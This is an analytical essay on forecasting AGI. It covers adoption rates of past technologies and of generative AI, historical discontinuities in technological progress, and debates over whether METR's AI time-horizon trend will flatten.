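Kurzweil's adoption times can't serve as evidence for a doubling every decade. The time to reach a quarter of Americans fell from 50 years for the telephone, which dates from 1876, to 7 years for the web, which opened to the public in 1991. That is one halving about every 40 years. At one halving per decade, the web would have reached a quarter of Americans in less than a week. This comparison doesn't refute Kurzweil, because he also holds that the acceleration is itself speeding up, which allows for slower halving in the past.

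One estimate is close to his rate. Fink and colleagues find that the lag halves about every 12 years for technologies invented after 1990. But that group contains only the 2G, 3G and 4G mobile networks, and the data measure how many people live within reach of a network, not how many use it. Each generation also had an advantage over the last, because phone companies can often put new equipment on masts they already own.

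The choice of start date can change an adoption time a lot. DeSilver notes that Tim Berners-Lee sketched the web in 1989, built it in late 1990 and made it public in August 1991. If adoption took seven years from 1991, it took nine from the sketch and fifteen from 1983, the year Fink and colleagues use for the internet.

Figures for the telephone show the same problem. According to the World Economic Forum (2018), landlines did not reach 80% of American households until the 1960s, more than 80 years after the telephone's invention in 1876. Yet Toll (2019), in *U.S. Smartphone Penetration hit 90% 10x Faster than Flush Toilets*, reports that the telephone took 66 years to reach 90% of households. Both can be right only if Toll's count starts at least 18 years after the invention.

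The measured speedup also depends on the adoption threshold. Toll's figures for reaching 90% of the United States are 74 years for the car, 66 for the telephone, 50 for electricity and 27 for the computer. These figures still fall over time, but only by a factor of two and a half from the telephone to the computer. The car is the slowest of the four by this measure, whereas in Fink and colleagues' cross-country estimates it arrived sooner than electricity or the telephone.

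Charts of adoption times, like the price studies, leave out failures such as 3D television, which never reached a quarter of the population. Fink and colleagues chose major technologies that both rich and poor countries had widely adopted.

Existing infrastructure explains much of why the web spread faster than the telephone. Telephone companies had to run a wire to every home, and the last stretch was slow and expensive to build. A telephone was also of little use until other people had one. The web ran at first over those same telephone wires, on computers that many people already owned. Kurzweil's seven-year figure for the web leaves out the decades of earlier work on telephones and computers that the web depended on.

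A technology can also improve quickly while spreading slowly. The price of transistors has fallen faster than almost any other on record, yet computers took 27 years to reach 90% of the United States by Toll's count. 4G networks arrived in the average country within two years, but they mainly gave people faster data on devices they already knew how to use. If Kurzweil is claiming that technology improves at an accelerating rate, records of improvement are better evidence than records of uptake.

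Even if faster adoption is a sign of AGI, adoption times will eventually stop being informative. Billions of people own phones and can install a free app in a minute, so a popular app could in principle reach a quarter of a country within weeks. Once adoption is that fast, adoption times have little room to shrink, however quickly the underlying technology improves.

### How quickly people took up generative AI

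The most careful comparison with earlier technologies comes from the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming. They use the Real-Time Population Survey, a national online survey of working-age Americans that has run since 2020 and has included questions on generative AI since August 2024 (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026, *What Work Does Generative AI Do*).

Deming explained the survey's design in the Harvard Gazette's *Generative AI embraced faster than internet, PCs*. The team copied the structure and question wording of the Current Population Survey, the official source of the American unemployment rate. That survey had asked about personal computers in 1984 and the internet in 2001, so the team could ask nearly the same questions of the same kind of sample. They then compared adoption of the three technologies at the same number of years after each one's first mass-market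 product.

In August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT's launch, 39.4% of adults aged 18 to 64 used generative AI. The internet had reached 20% after two years, and the personal computer had reached 20% after three, the earliest point with data. The computer's three years run from 1981, when the IBM PC launched, to the 1984 survey. Counting from 1977, when the Apple II went on sale, would make the computer's adoption look even slower.

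The working paper found that 23% of employed people had used generative AI for work in the previous week, and that uptake at work had been as fast as the personal computer's. The published version, *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2026), raised the share to 27% and found that uptake at work had been faster than the computer's. Since a revision of four percentage points changed the conclusion, the lead at work is probably modest. Both versions found that overall uptake, including use at home, was faster than that of the personal computer or the internet.

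The survey's quarterly series, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* (2026), now puts adoption at 44.6% in the first wave and 61.8% in the second quarter of 2026. The companion series, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* (2026), shows use for work rising from 33.3% to 45.2% of employed adults over the same period.

Uptake went from almost nothing to 45% in 21 months and then slowed to about ten points a year, which does not fit an ordinary logistic curve towards 100%. The growth since 2024 corresponds to a $k$ of about 0.40, and at that rate the climb from 10% to 45% would have taken five years.

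A rush of people trying a free product on their own initiative would produce this pattern. A Bass model in which only 70% of adults ever use generative AI, imitation plays no part and $\alpha$ is 0.58 predicts 45% adoption after 21 months and 61% after 42, both within a point of the survey's figures. If this model is right, uptake is already close to its ceiling. But the latest quarterly rise, of almost four points, was larger than the model predicts, and a slower spread among the remaining adults would also fit the data. The ceiling therefore remains uncertain, even with two years of good surveys.

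The headline figure also counts anyone who answers yes, however little they use the software. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* (2026) puts adoption at 62% of working-age adults in May 2026. Nearly 90% of those adopters use the software every week, but only about a quarter, or about 15% of working-age adults, use it every day.

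Surveys of AI use at work disagree even about whether it is growing. The Stanford tracker lists two that show continued growth towards 50% of workers and one, by Hartley and colleagues, that shows a decline. Gallup, which ran one of the two surveys showing growth, asked 23,717 employees in February 2026 and found that half used AI at work and 13% used it daily (Tech Newsday, *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce*, 2026). Company surveys give lower figures. According to Allen's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026), about 18% of American firms had adopted AI at the end of 2025, while about 41% of workers were using generative AI on the job.

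The way adoption is defined can change the measured rate by more than half. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* says that generative AI reached 53% of the population within three years, and ranks the United States 24th in the world at 28.3%. An adoption figure for AI is comparable with one for the telephone only if both count the same thing.

Adoption rates don't measure how much of the work AI does. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* estimates that workers used AI for between 1% and 7% of all working hours in late 2024, and that it saved them time equal to 1.4% of all hours. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), which uses more recent data from the same survey, finds that in more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI. But fewer than 3% of job tasks are done with AI by at least half of the workers who perform them.

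In Narayanan and Pace's model, the new good's share is its share of output. For AI and human labour, the corresponding figure would be the share of work that AI performs. The 62% figure counts adults who use generative AI at all, so it does not estimate that share. Even the figure of 1% to 7% of hours overstates it, because people were also working during those hours.

### What fast uptake is evidence of

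Low cost and easy access explain much of why generative AI spread so quickly. Most of the tools are free or nearly free, as Stanford HAI notes, while an early personal computer was a major purchase. Deming points out that generative AI builds on computers and internet connections that were already in place.

People must also find the tools useful, since they keep using them every week. Stanford HAI estimates that Americans get $172 billion a year of value from generative AI beyond what they pay for it, up from $112 billion the year before. This is evidence against the software being a passing novelty. A forecaster who expected people to lose interest after a few months should now think more highly of the software, and perhaps of the prospects for AI in general.

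Uptake this fast is evidence that AGI is near only to the extent that it would have been less likely if AGI were far away. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving within ten years. She thinks uptake this fast had a 90% chance if AGI is that close and a 70% chance if it isn't, because a free and useful writing assistant would spread quickly either way. By Bayes' rule, her 30% should rise to about 36%. To raise it much further, she would have to believe that a technology far from AGI was unlikely to spread this fast, which is hard to believe given how quickly the web and mobile phones spread.

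We also can't date AGI from adoption rates, because no level of adoption corresponds to it. Cars, telephones, electricity and flush toilets all passed 90% of American households. If generative AI does the same in 2030, that will show only that nearly everyone found some use for it. Deming makes the related point that many commercial applications don't require the human-level intelligence that some companies are trying to build.

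## How often has technological progress departed suddenly from its trend?

The price hindcasts covered only products already on sale, so they provide little evidence about inventions that far exceed an earlier trend. If such jumps are common, AGI could arrive long before the date extrapolated from any trend.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, spent several years looking for such leaps in the history of other technologies. It hoped to use this history as a baseline for judging whether AI is likely to make a leap on the way to human-level ability. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) notes that advanced AI developed during a large leap would arguably arrive sooner than predicted and be more disruptive.

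### Measuring a leap in years

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* sets out the calculation. The researchers pick a metric, such as the longest bridge span, and collect its record values over time. For each new record, they decide whether earlier progress looks linear or exponential and work out its average rate. They then calculate how long the old trend would have taken to produce the latest gain, and subtract the time that actually passed. For linear progress, the size of the discontinuity in years is

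$$D = \frac{x_1 - x_0}{r} - \Delta t$$

Here $x_0$ is the previous record, $x_1$ is the new one, $r$ is the old yearly gain and $\Delta t$ is the years between the two records. In AI Impacts' example, a technology stands at 600 units and has been improving by 2 units a year. Five years later, a new version reaches 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. If progress is exponential at rate $g$, the first term becomes $\ln(x_1/x_0)/g$.

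AI Impacts calls a discontinuity moderate if it exceeds 10 years of progress at the previous rate, and large if it exceeds 100. It calls a discontinuity robust if a researcher judges that the new value clearly departs from an established trend, which is hard to show when the earlier data are noisy or sparse. If a field stands still for a century and then makes all the expected progress at once, there is no discontinuity, because the field has only caught up with its trend.

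Since the unit is years, the same tenfold gain counts as a much larger discontinuity in a slow field than in a fast one.

### Ten events worth more than a century

Katja Grace, one of the group's researchers, reported the results in April 2020 in *Discontinuous progress in history*, which gives the number of trends as 37 in the introduction and 38 in the summary. The latest version of AI Impacts' main page, from March 2021, also gives 38. It lists ten events that caused large, robust discontinuities and 53 that caused smaller or less robust ones.

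| Event | Year | Metric | Size in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | about 2650 BC | Height of tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| SS Great Eastern | 1858 | Ship size | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | 351 |
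| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Longest bridge span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive power per unit of weight | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile | 1957 | Speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| YBa2Cu3O7, a ceramic superconductor | 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* measures how fast a 140-character message could cross the ocean. Before 1858, messages went by ship, at a record speed of about 14 knots, or nine days for the crossing. The first telegraph cable took 16 hours to carry 98 words. At that pace, 140 characters would take about four hours, equivalent to a ship travelling at roughly 750 knots. If ships had been gaining about a third of a knot a year, the leap would equal around 2,000 years of progress, close to AI Impacts' figure. Treating the same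 gain as exponential growth of 2.5% a year would shrink the leap to about 160 years. That is still large, but the exact size depends heavily on the curve the researcher chooses.

Explosives had improved much more slowly. One kilogram of the weakest early explosives was as powerful as half a kilogram of TNT, and it took about a thousand years to raise that figure to two kilograms. The atomic bombs of 1945 raised it to around 4,500 kilograms, which is about 11 more doublings. The previous two doublings had taken roughly 500 years each, so 11 more at that rate would have taken over 5,000 years. AI Impacts estimates that the jump equaled about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate.

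Some leaps came from steady progress that had no effect on the record until it passed a threshold. The Wright brothers' 1903 plane flew at about 30 miles an hour, a speed that the fastest ocean liners averaged by 1909. If the plane could have crossed the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend. But planes couldn't cross nonstop until 1919, and by then they were about four times as fast as the record liner. Ballistic missiles also had a threshold, because they are unpowered for most of their flight and must reach around 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic. Grace argues that anyone who saw that rocket speeds were rising faster than plane speeds could have forecast this leap.

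### Penicillin and deaths from syphilis

A famous invention may cause no discontinuity. Penicillin became the standard treatment for syphilis in the 1940s, and doctors generally credit it with a steep fall in the disease. AI Impacts' *Penicillin and historic syphilis trends* (2020) looked for a discontinuity in American deaths from syphilis between 1916 and 2015 and found none. The largest drop below the trend equalled five years of progress, half the minimum AI Impacts requires for a moderate discontinuity. That drop came in about 1940, two years before American factories had made enough penicillin to treat ten people. A national campaign against syphilis started in 1938, but the researchers call the timing strange and say they may have misunderstood something.

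Penicillin doesn't seem to have cured a larger share of the syphilis patients who completed treatment. A 1962 review gave cure rates of above 90% for the earlier combination of arsenic and bismuth and about 85% for penicillin. But the earlier treatment took about a year, compared with about eight days for penicillin, and could be seriously toxic, so perhaps only a quarter of patients received enough of it to be cured. A measure that included treatment time and side effects might therefore show a leap, but AI Impacts doubts that the leap would be large. Progress was already fast before penicillin, since the arsenic drug Salvarsan had been an enormous improvement on mercury in 1910.

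### Why the study gives no base rate

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, contain at least one large, robust discontinuity. The researchers went looking for discontinuities, so this percentage can't be applied to technologies in general. They collected about ninety suggestions, partly by asking on Facebook and Quora and by searching Google Images for abrupt graphs. Discover magazine reported that they offered between 50 and 500 dollars for strong historical examples. AI Impacts calls its collection "heavily skewed" towards large discontinuities and treats the frequency it found as a loose upper bound.

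Whether progress looks sudden depends as much on the metric as on the technology. Nuclear weapons abruptly increased explosive power per kilogram, but AI Impacts found no clear improvement in explosive power per dollar. The first telegraph cable abruptly sped up short messages, but a ship would have delivered anything longer than about 1,400 words sooner. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) multiplied the amount of data each technology could carry by the distance it could carry it, and found no discontinuity of more than ten years between 1840 and 2015. The page carries a warning about uncorrected errors, though AI Impacts thinks they probably don't affect this result.

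Discontinuities were most common in product features that people value but that are not the product's main purpose, such as the size of a ship. The 16 metrics of this kind averaged 4.6 discontinuities each. Six metrics came closer to measuring how well a product does its job, such as the amount of cotton one worker can clean in a day. These averaged 0.3 discontinuities each, none of them large. The groups are small and are not random samples, but they suggest that progress is smoother on the measures that matter most to users.

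In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, Nuño Sempere tried to estimate a base rate for discontinuities. He read about 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list that presumably wasn't compiled with discontinuities in mind, and judged that 19 had made a leap, 13 might have and 18 probably hadn't. He considered 12 of the leaps big. Guessing that a third of those would pass AI Impacts' tests, he estimated that roughly 10% of technologies have a large, robust discontinuity at some point.

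Sempere's sample is fairer, but his judgements are rougher, and others dispute some of them. He lists the MOSFET, the type of transistor that made integrated circuits possible, as a possible big leap. A commenter on *Conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism*, a debate about AI published on LessWrong, replied that the measure that matters is probably computations per dollar. Its growth rate hardly changed around 1959, when the MOSFET was invented, according to figures from Nordhaus. An important advance in computer hardware can therefore have little effect on the price trend that AGI forecasters use.

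### If smooth progress is normal

Some people conclude from this history that anyone who expects AGI to appear suddenly should explain why AI will differ from most technologies. Even in AI Impacts' skewed collection, the average trend had only about one large, robust discontinuity per thousand years. At that rate, a trend has about a 2% chance of one in the next 20 years.

The study's two AI trends were also fairly smooth. Ratings of the best chess programs between 1984 and 2018 were never more than about four years ahead of their trend. AlexNet, the neural network that won a major image-recognition contest in 2012, was only a few years ahead of its trend, though that trend was based on just two years of earlier results. Grace cautions that two trends are a small sample.

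The best objection to forecasting AGI from past technologies is that the history of ships and bridges can't show how intelligence works. In 1930, a thousand years of data on chemical explosives would have been a poor guide to the power of a nuclear bomb, and even a crude understanding of nuclear physics would have been a better one. If AGI needs a method as different from today's AI as fission is from TNT, the average behaviour of other technologies is almost irrelevant. A commenter on the LessWrong debate thinks much of the disagreement depends on whether general intelligence is different in kind from what neural networks already do, and doubts that it is. If AGI is a larger or better-trained version of existing systems, trends in those systems remain relevant.

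AI Impacts' ten-year cut-off creates another problem for applying its results to AI. In a field where performance doubles every year, a leap of nine years would be a 500-fold improvement, but AI Impacts wouldn't count it. A commenter on Sempere's essay considered a secret AI project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, costing $1 trillion when the largest known projects cost about $100 million. Even that ten-thousandfold increase in spending would have put the project slightly less than four years ahead of the trend in training compute. The commenter took this as a reason to expect no large discontinuity. It also means that an AI system could be far more powerful than any before it without counting as a discontinuity.

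### When a new method takes over

Other readers of the same history stress that large leaps happen, often when one method replaces another. Six of the ten largest leaps fit this description. Telegraph cables replaced ships twice, because the first cable soon failed. Planes replaced ships, missiles replaced planes, fission replaced chemical explosives, and ceramics replaced metal alloys as the best superconductors. The other four were mostly bigger or more extreme versions of things people already built.

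These sudden jumps may also bring faster progress afterwards. Grace counted 15 trends whose growth rate changed sharply at least once, and in 14 of them one of those changes coincided with a discontinuity. She describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. After the investigation, she thought large discontinuities were more common than she had believed, though still not very common. On average, they accounted for 14% of the progress in a trend.

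A new method could therefore make AI much more capable in a single step. But a technology is much more likely to leap at some point in its history than at one particular point, as another commenter on the LessWrong debate argued in response to Sempere's figures. AI's leap could already have happened, or could come long after AGI exists. In a rough adjustment for AI, Sempere gave a 30% chance that it ever has a large, robust discontinuity and, if it is the kind of technology that does, a 2% chance of one each year. Those figures imply about a 10% chance within 20 years, five times the estimate from AI Impacts' average. Sempere says he did not reach the 30% and 2% figures in a principled way.

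Many record-breaking inventions also needed years of further work before they were very useful. The first transatlantic telegraph cable lasted only weeks, the steamship Great Eastern lost money, and the Paris Gun was too inaccurate to hit a target smaller than a city. This pattern is harder to apply to AGI, because the definition already requires it to do most cognitive work well, so a crude prototype wouldn't qualify. Such a prototype might come years earlier and give forecasters a trend to follow, as the Wright brothers' plane did for transatlantic flight.

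### Steady progress can still be fast

Evidence against sudden leaps does not show that AGI is far away, because steady progress can be fast. Suppose that AGI requires a thousandfold improvement on some measure of ability. With steady progress, AGI would arrive in about ten years if the measure doubles every year, and in about 250 years if it doubles every 25 years. In the slower case, even a sudden leap equal to a century of progress would leave AGI about 150 years away.

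Steady progress can also surprise people. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training), compared with 17 billion in the largest earlier model. Sempere suggested that GPT-3 might be a discontinuity, partly because its abilities passed what he considered a threshold for "scarily good". A commenter replied that it was a near-perfect example of *continuous* progress, because its accuracy in predicting text had improved about as much as expected from the trend in earlier models. Both could be right, since a system can become useful or alarming at a particular point even if the underlying measure improves smoothly.

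Evidence for continuity makes some early dates for AGI less likely. A history with few sudden leaps is a reason to doubt that AGI will arrive in 2030 if the trend points to 2050, but it is no reason to expect a later date if the trend points to 2030. To argue that AGI is distant, a forecaster needs evidence that the trend is shallow, that AGI lies far along it, or that progress will slow. Whether the slope of AI ability measures has recently changed is a separate question from whether those measures have jumped.

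## Can anyone tell when a steady trend will slow or speed up?

A forecaster who extends a trend in AI ability to AGI has to assume something about its future slope. Every exponential eventually turns into an S-curve, as critics often point out, but we can't infer from that whether this one will flatten before or after AI reaches AGI. The trend could also steepen, which would bring AGI forward.

Much of this dispute concerns one chart by METR, a Berkeley non-profit that evaluates AI models. The chart shows that the length of software tasks models can complete has doubled every few months. The Indian Express's *How do you measure an AI boom?* compares the chart to Moore's law and reports that investors and researchers search it for signs that the boom is fading or accelerating.

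### Why early data don't reveal the ceiling

The gap between a logistic curve and the exponential that it resembles early on has a simple form:

$$\frac{Q(t)}{L\,e^{k(t-t_0)}} = 1 - \frac{Q(t)}{L}$$

The left side is the logistic divided by that exponential. When $Q$ reaches 5% of its ceiling, it is 5% below the exponential, and at half its ceiling, it is half the exponential. If growth starts by doubling every four months, $Q$ takes only 17 months to climb from 5% to 50% of its ceiling, so there may be little warning of the slowdown.

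Suppose AI models can now complete five-hour tasks, and that this length has been doubling every four months. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 hours and an inflection point 17 months away fits that record. So does one with a ceiling of 1,000 hours and an inflection point 30 months away. The lower curve is now 5% below its initial exponential trend and the higher one is 0.5% below, but no measure of AI ability is precise enough to detect the difference. Yet if AGI required the ability to complete 500-hour tasks, only the higher curve would ever reach it.

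Forecasters can estimate where growth will level off only once it has fallen below its early exponential trend by more than the error in their data. If measurements could easily be wrong by a factor of two, they have to wait until roughly the curve's inflection point.

### A sigmoid fitted to METR's data

METR times skilled people on a set of tasks and then has AI models attempt the same tasks. It assumes that a model's chance of success, $p$, depends on how long the task takes a person:

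$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a human takes to do the task, and $\beta$ measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon, $h$, is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that human time predicted success well. METR also cautioned that models at the time couldn't reliably handle even fairly low-skilled computer work, such as that of a remote executive assistant.

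According to METR, the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR predicted that if the trend continued, AI would within five years automate many software tasks that take people a month. It had also considered a sigmoid curve, but put the inflection point far in the future.

Ge, Bastani and Bastani, of the University of Pennsylvania, reached a very different date in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026). They fitted a logistic curve to METR's figures for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 (released in February 2019) to GPT-5.1 Codex Max (November 2025). The best fit put the inflection point at 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper appeared.

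The date depends on whether the fit measures errors as percentages or in minutes. METR fitted its trend to the logarithm of the horizon, so a 10% error counts equally for every model. Ge and colleagues minimised squared errors in the horizon itself. A 10% error is 0.4 minutes for GPT-4, whose horizon was about four minutes, but 18 minutes for GPT-5, whose horizon was about three hours. After squaring, GPT-5's error counts about 2,000 times as much. Their fit therefore depends mostly on the five models from 2025, whose horizons rose by roughly similar amounts of time rather than by similar percentages.

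Logarithms are probably the better choice here, because METR's estimates are less certain for longer horizons, and a method that gives the longest horizons the most influence relies most on the least certain estimates.

On their own measure, Ge and colleagues' logistic curve had a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. But the logistic curve has an extra parameter, and they fitted the curve to minimise that error, while METR's curve minimises errors in logarithms. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair. They also tested every curve on the data they had used to fit it.

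Their second model treats AI ability as the product of two technologies. One is the base language model, and the other is reasoning, meaning extra training that teaches a model to work through a problem in steps before answering. OpenAI released the first such model, o1-preview, in September 2024. For a reasoning model released on date $d$, the horizon is

$$h = \gamma_1\, b(d)\,\bigl(1 + \gamma_2\, r(d)\bigr)$$

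Here $b$ is base ability, $r$ is reasoning ability, and the constants $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ set how much each contributes. If $b$ and $r$ are both sigmoids, the estimated inflection points are 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The combined curve stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off.

Ge and colleagues prove a general result about products of S-curves. If an ability is the product of three S-curves that each grow at 20% a year early on, it grows at about 73% a year. The rate falls to 44% when one curve levels off, to 20% when a second does, and to almost nothing when the third does. For growth to stay exponential, new technologies have to appear about as fast as old ones run out. The forecast therefore depends on whether there will be another advance in AI as large as reasoning. Ge and colleagues say only knowledge of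 the field can settle that question.

The two-part model's fit is weak evidence for its shape. When Ge and colleagues replaced the sigmoids with exponentials, the mean squared error was 2,875, more than eight times that of METR's curve. Yet the exponential version can reproduce a single exponential almost exactly if $\gamma_2$ is tiny, so it should be able to fit at least as well as METR's curve. It did worse because the researchers fitted it to AI models' successes and failures on individual tasks but scored it on horizons.

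Ge and colleagues call continued exponential growth plausible and say they were not trying to establish a rigorous forecast. They wanted to show that the exponential forecast was fragile. Their paper shows that a different fitting method can move the inflection point by years, which also makes their own date fragile.

### What later models did

More capable models soon followed. The table's horizons for models up to February 2026 come from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), and its last figure is METR's, from May.

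| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Early 2026 | at least 16 hours |

On a logistic curve, the ceiling is twice the level at the inflection point. Ge and colleagues' simple sigmoid had its inflection point two months before GPT-5 came out. GPT-5 had a horizon of about three hours, so the curve implied a ceiling of about six hours at most. Claude Opus 4.6 reached twice that in the month they published, and Claude Mythos Preview had a longer horizon still.

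These results don't refute the two-part model, which would have looked much like an exponential until July 2026. A better test is METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, some abilities were still improving exponentially. That counts against a general plateau starting in July, though only four months had passed.

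The same update found much weaker performance on tasks that require judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One explanation is that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, works best when a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. A steady trend on checkable tasks can therefore continue while other abilities that AGI needs lag behind.

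METR's recent estimates are also too uncertain to show clearly whether the trend has changed. To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs some tasks the model can solve and others it can't, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest in the set. METR estimated its time horizon at 12 hours, with a range of 5 to 66 hours. If o1's 40-minute estimate is exact, the doubling time between the two models was about three and a half months, but given that range it could have been anywhere from two to five months. As Lee notes, the apparent acceleration in early 2026 could be real or a statistical artefact. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks METR had at the time.

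Changing the required success rate can make the same progress look different. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that in late 2025 Claude Opus 4.5 set a record time horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes at a 50% success rate. At 80%, its horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as that of older models. Someone watching the 80% figures might have concluded that progress had stalled. A few months later, after METR revised its task set, Claude Mythos Preview reached about four hours at 80%.

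### Exponential in what units?

Whether AI progress looks exponential also depends on which measure is plotted. Under METR's formula with $\beta = 1$, a model with a one-hour horizon has an 11% chance of completing an eight-hour task. If the horizon doubles every four months, it reaches eight hours a year later and the chance rises to 50%. After another year, the chance is 89%. The success rate follows an S-curve even though the horizon keeps growing exponentially, so scores that flatten near 100% show only that the test has become too easy.

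Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI has no proper scale of ability. Each extra degree on a thermometer represents the same increase in temperature, but an extra point on an AI test could represent a small improvement or a huge one. Tests can usually show which of two models is better, but not how much better. If Lewis is right, even a perfect record of test scores couldn't show whether ability is growing exponentially or slowing.

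Time horizons are an attempt to solve this problem, because hours of human work have a meaning outside the test. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (October 2026), the UC Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian examined how well this works by reanalysing METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the relationship from the data.

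The fitted curve relating task length to difficulty for AI is close to METR's assumption over most of the range but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where a 30-minute task is hardly more difficult than a 2-minute one. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The curve predicted results better than METR's method on tasks it had not been fitted to, mainly for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

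This doesn't overturn the exponential trend, and Nguyen and Fithian say they don't challenge it. When they estimated each model's ability without converting it into human time, the results were almost identical to METR's horizons after rescaling. Extending the trend is a bigger problem, because METR's tasks reached only about 30 hours at the time and longer ones may not follow the same pattern. If week-long tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than day-long ones, horizons will rise sharply with little improvement in the models. If they are far more difficult, horizons will grow more slowly even if ability keeps growing at the same pace.

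Other critics doubt that the tasks represent real work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that they are unrealistic, partly because computers score every task and models never have to coordinate with anyone else. Witkin also objects that the human times come from a small, biased sample. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR typically had about four people attempt each task, and for 29% of the tasks it used an expert's estimate instead of a measured time. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, notes that the chart covers only software and that a 50% success rate is far from reliable. He also thinks much of the recent improvement comes from tools added to the models, such as programs that run and check code.

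Bias in the human times wouldn't necessarily distort the trend. If METR overestimated every human time by a factor of three, each horizon would be three times too long, but the doubling time would be unchanged. At four months per doubling, the projected date for reaching any horizon would move by about six months. Differences between test tasks and real work matter more if they grow over time.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses figures from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. He estimates the 80% horizon, the length of task that AI completes with 80% success, at about 16 minutes for real research tasks at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolations from METR's chart give horizons 33 and 41 times as long. Part of the gap arises because METR's times are for generally skilled programmers, and an expert in the relevant area could be up to ten times faster.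 Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than those extrapolations predict.

OpenAI's figures look less discouraging at lower success rates. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that, between March and October, success rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The odds of success roughly tripled in both groups. In the same data, doubling the length of a task cuts the odds by a factor of between 1.6 and 2, so a tripling is equivalent to handling tasks three to five times as long. At that rate, the length of task that AI can handle doubles every three to four and a half months, close to METR's trend. This is a rough calculation from two groups of tasks, but it suggests that even if AI performs much worse on real work than on tests, its progress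 on real work need not be slow.

### How long should an unexplained trend last?

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander argues that forecasters have often expected trends to flatten too soon. The United Nations kept predicting that falling birth rates would level off in some countries, but they continued to fall. Official forecasters kept predicting that annual solar installations would stop growing, but they continued to grow. His third example is Ge and colleagues' paper.

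The solar forecasts come from the International Energy Agency's World Energy Outlook, which Alexander attributes to a "World Energy Organization". He relies on a chart by A.E. Hoekstra, not on the outlooks themselves. The errors he describes match those in forecasts of solar costs, which were too high for years. But he chose his three examples because forecasters expected a slowdown too soon, so they can't show how often forecasters make that mistake. They leave out trends that flattened on time or earlier than expected. Even birth rates may have stopped falling in South Korea.

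Alexander also says that when nobody understands a trend, the best guess is that it will last about as long again as it already has. He dates the current era of AI progress from 2019, so in 2026 he expects about seven more years, with a 22% chance that the trend ends within two.

The 22% comes from assuming that we encounter the trend at a random point in its life. If it has lasted $a$ years, it will end within the next $x$ years only if more than $a/(a+x)$ of its life is already over. Since every fraction is equally likely, the chance is

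$$P = 1 - \frac{a}{a+x}$$

With $a = 7$ and $x = 2$, this gives $1 - 7/9$, or 22%. The chance reaches 50% when $x = a$, so the median is seven more years. The trend has a 58% chance of lasting at least five more years and a 41% chance of lasting at least ten. The average is infinite because the formula leaves a small chance that the trend lasts for a very long time.

The assumption that we are seeing a trend at a random point in its life is doubtful for AI, because people usually notice a trend only after it has become impressive, which may be late in its life. The rule also leaves out all other evidence, such as how fast companies are building data centres. Alexander accepts this and recommends the rule only to people who don't trust any detailed model of AI progress.

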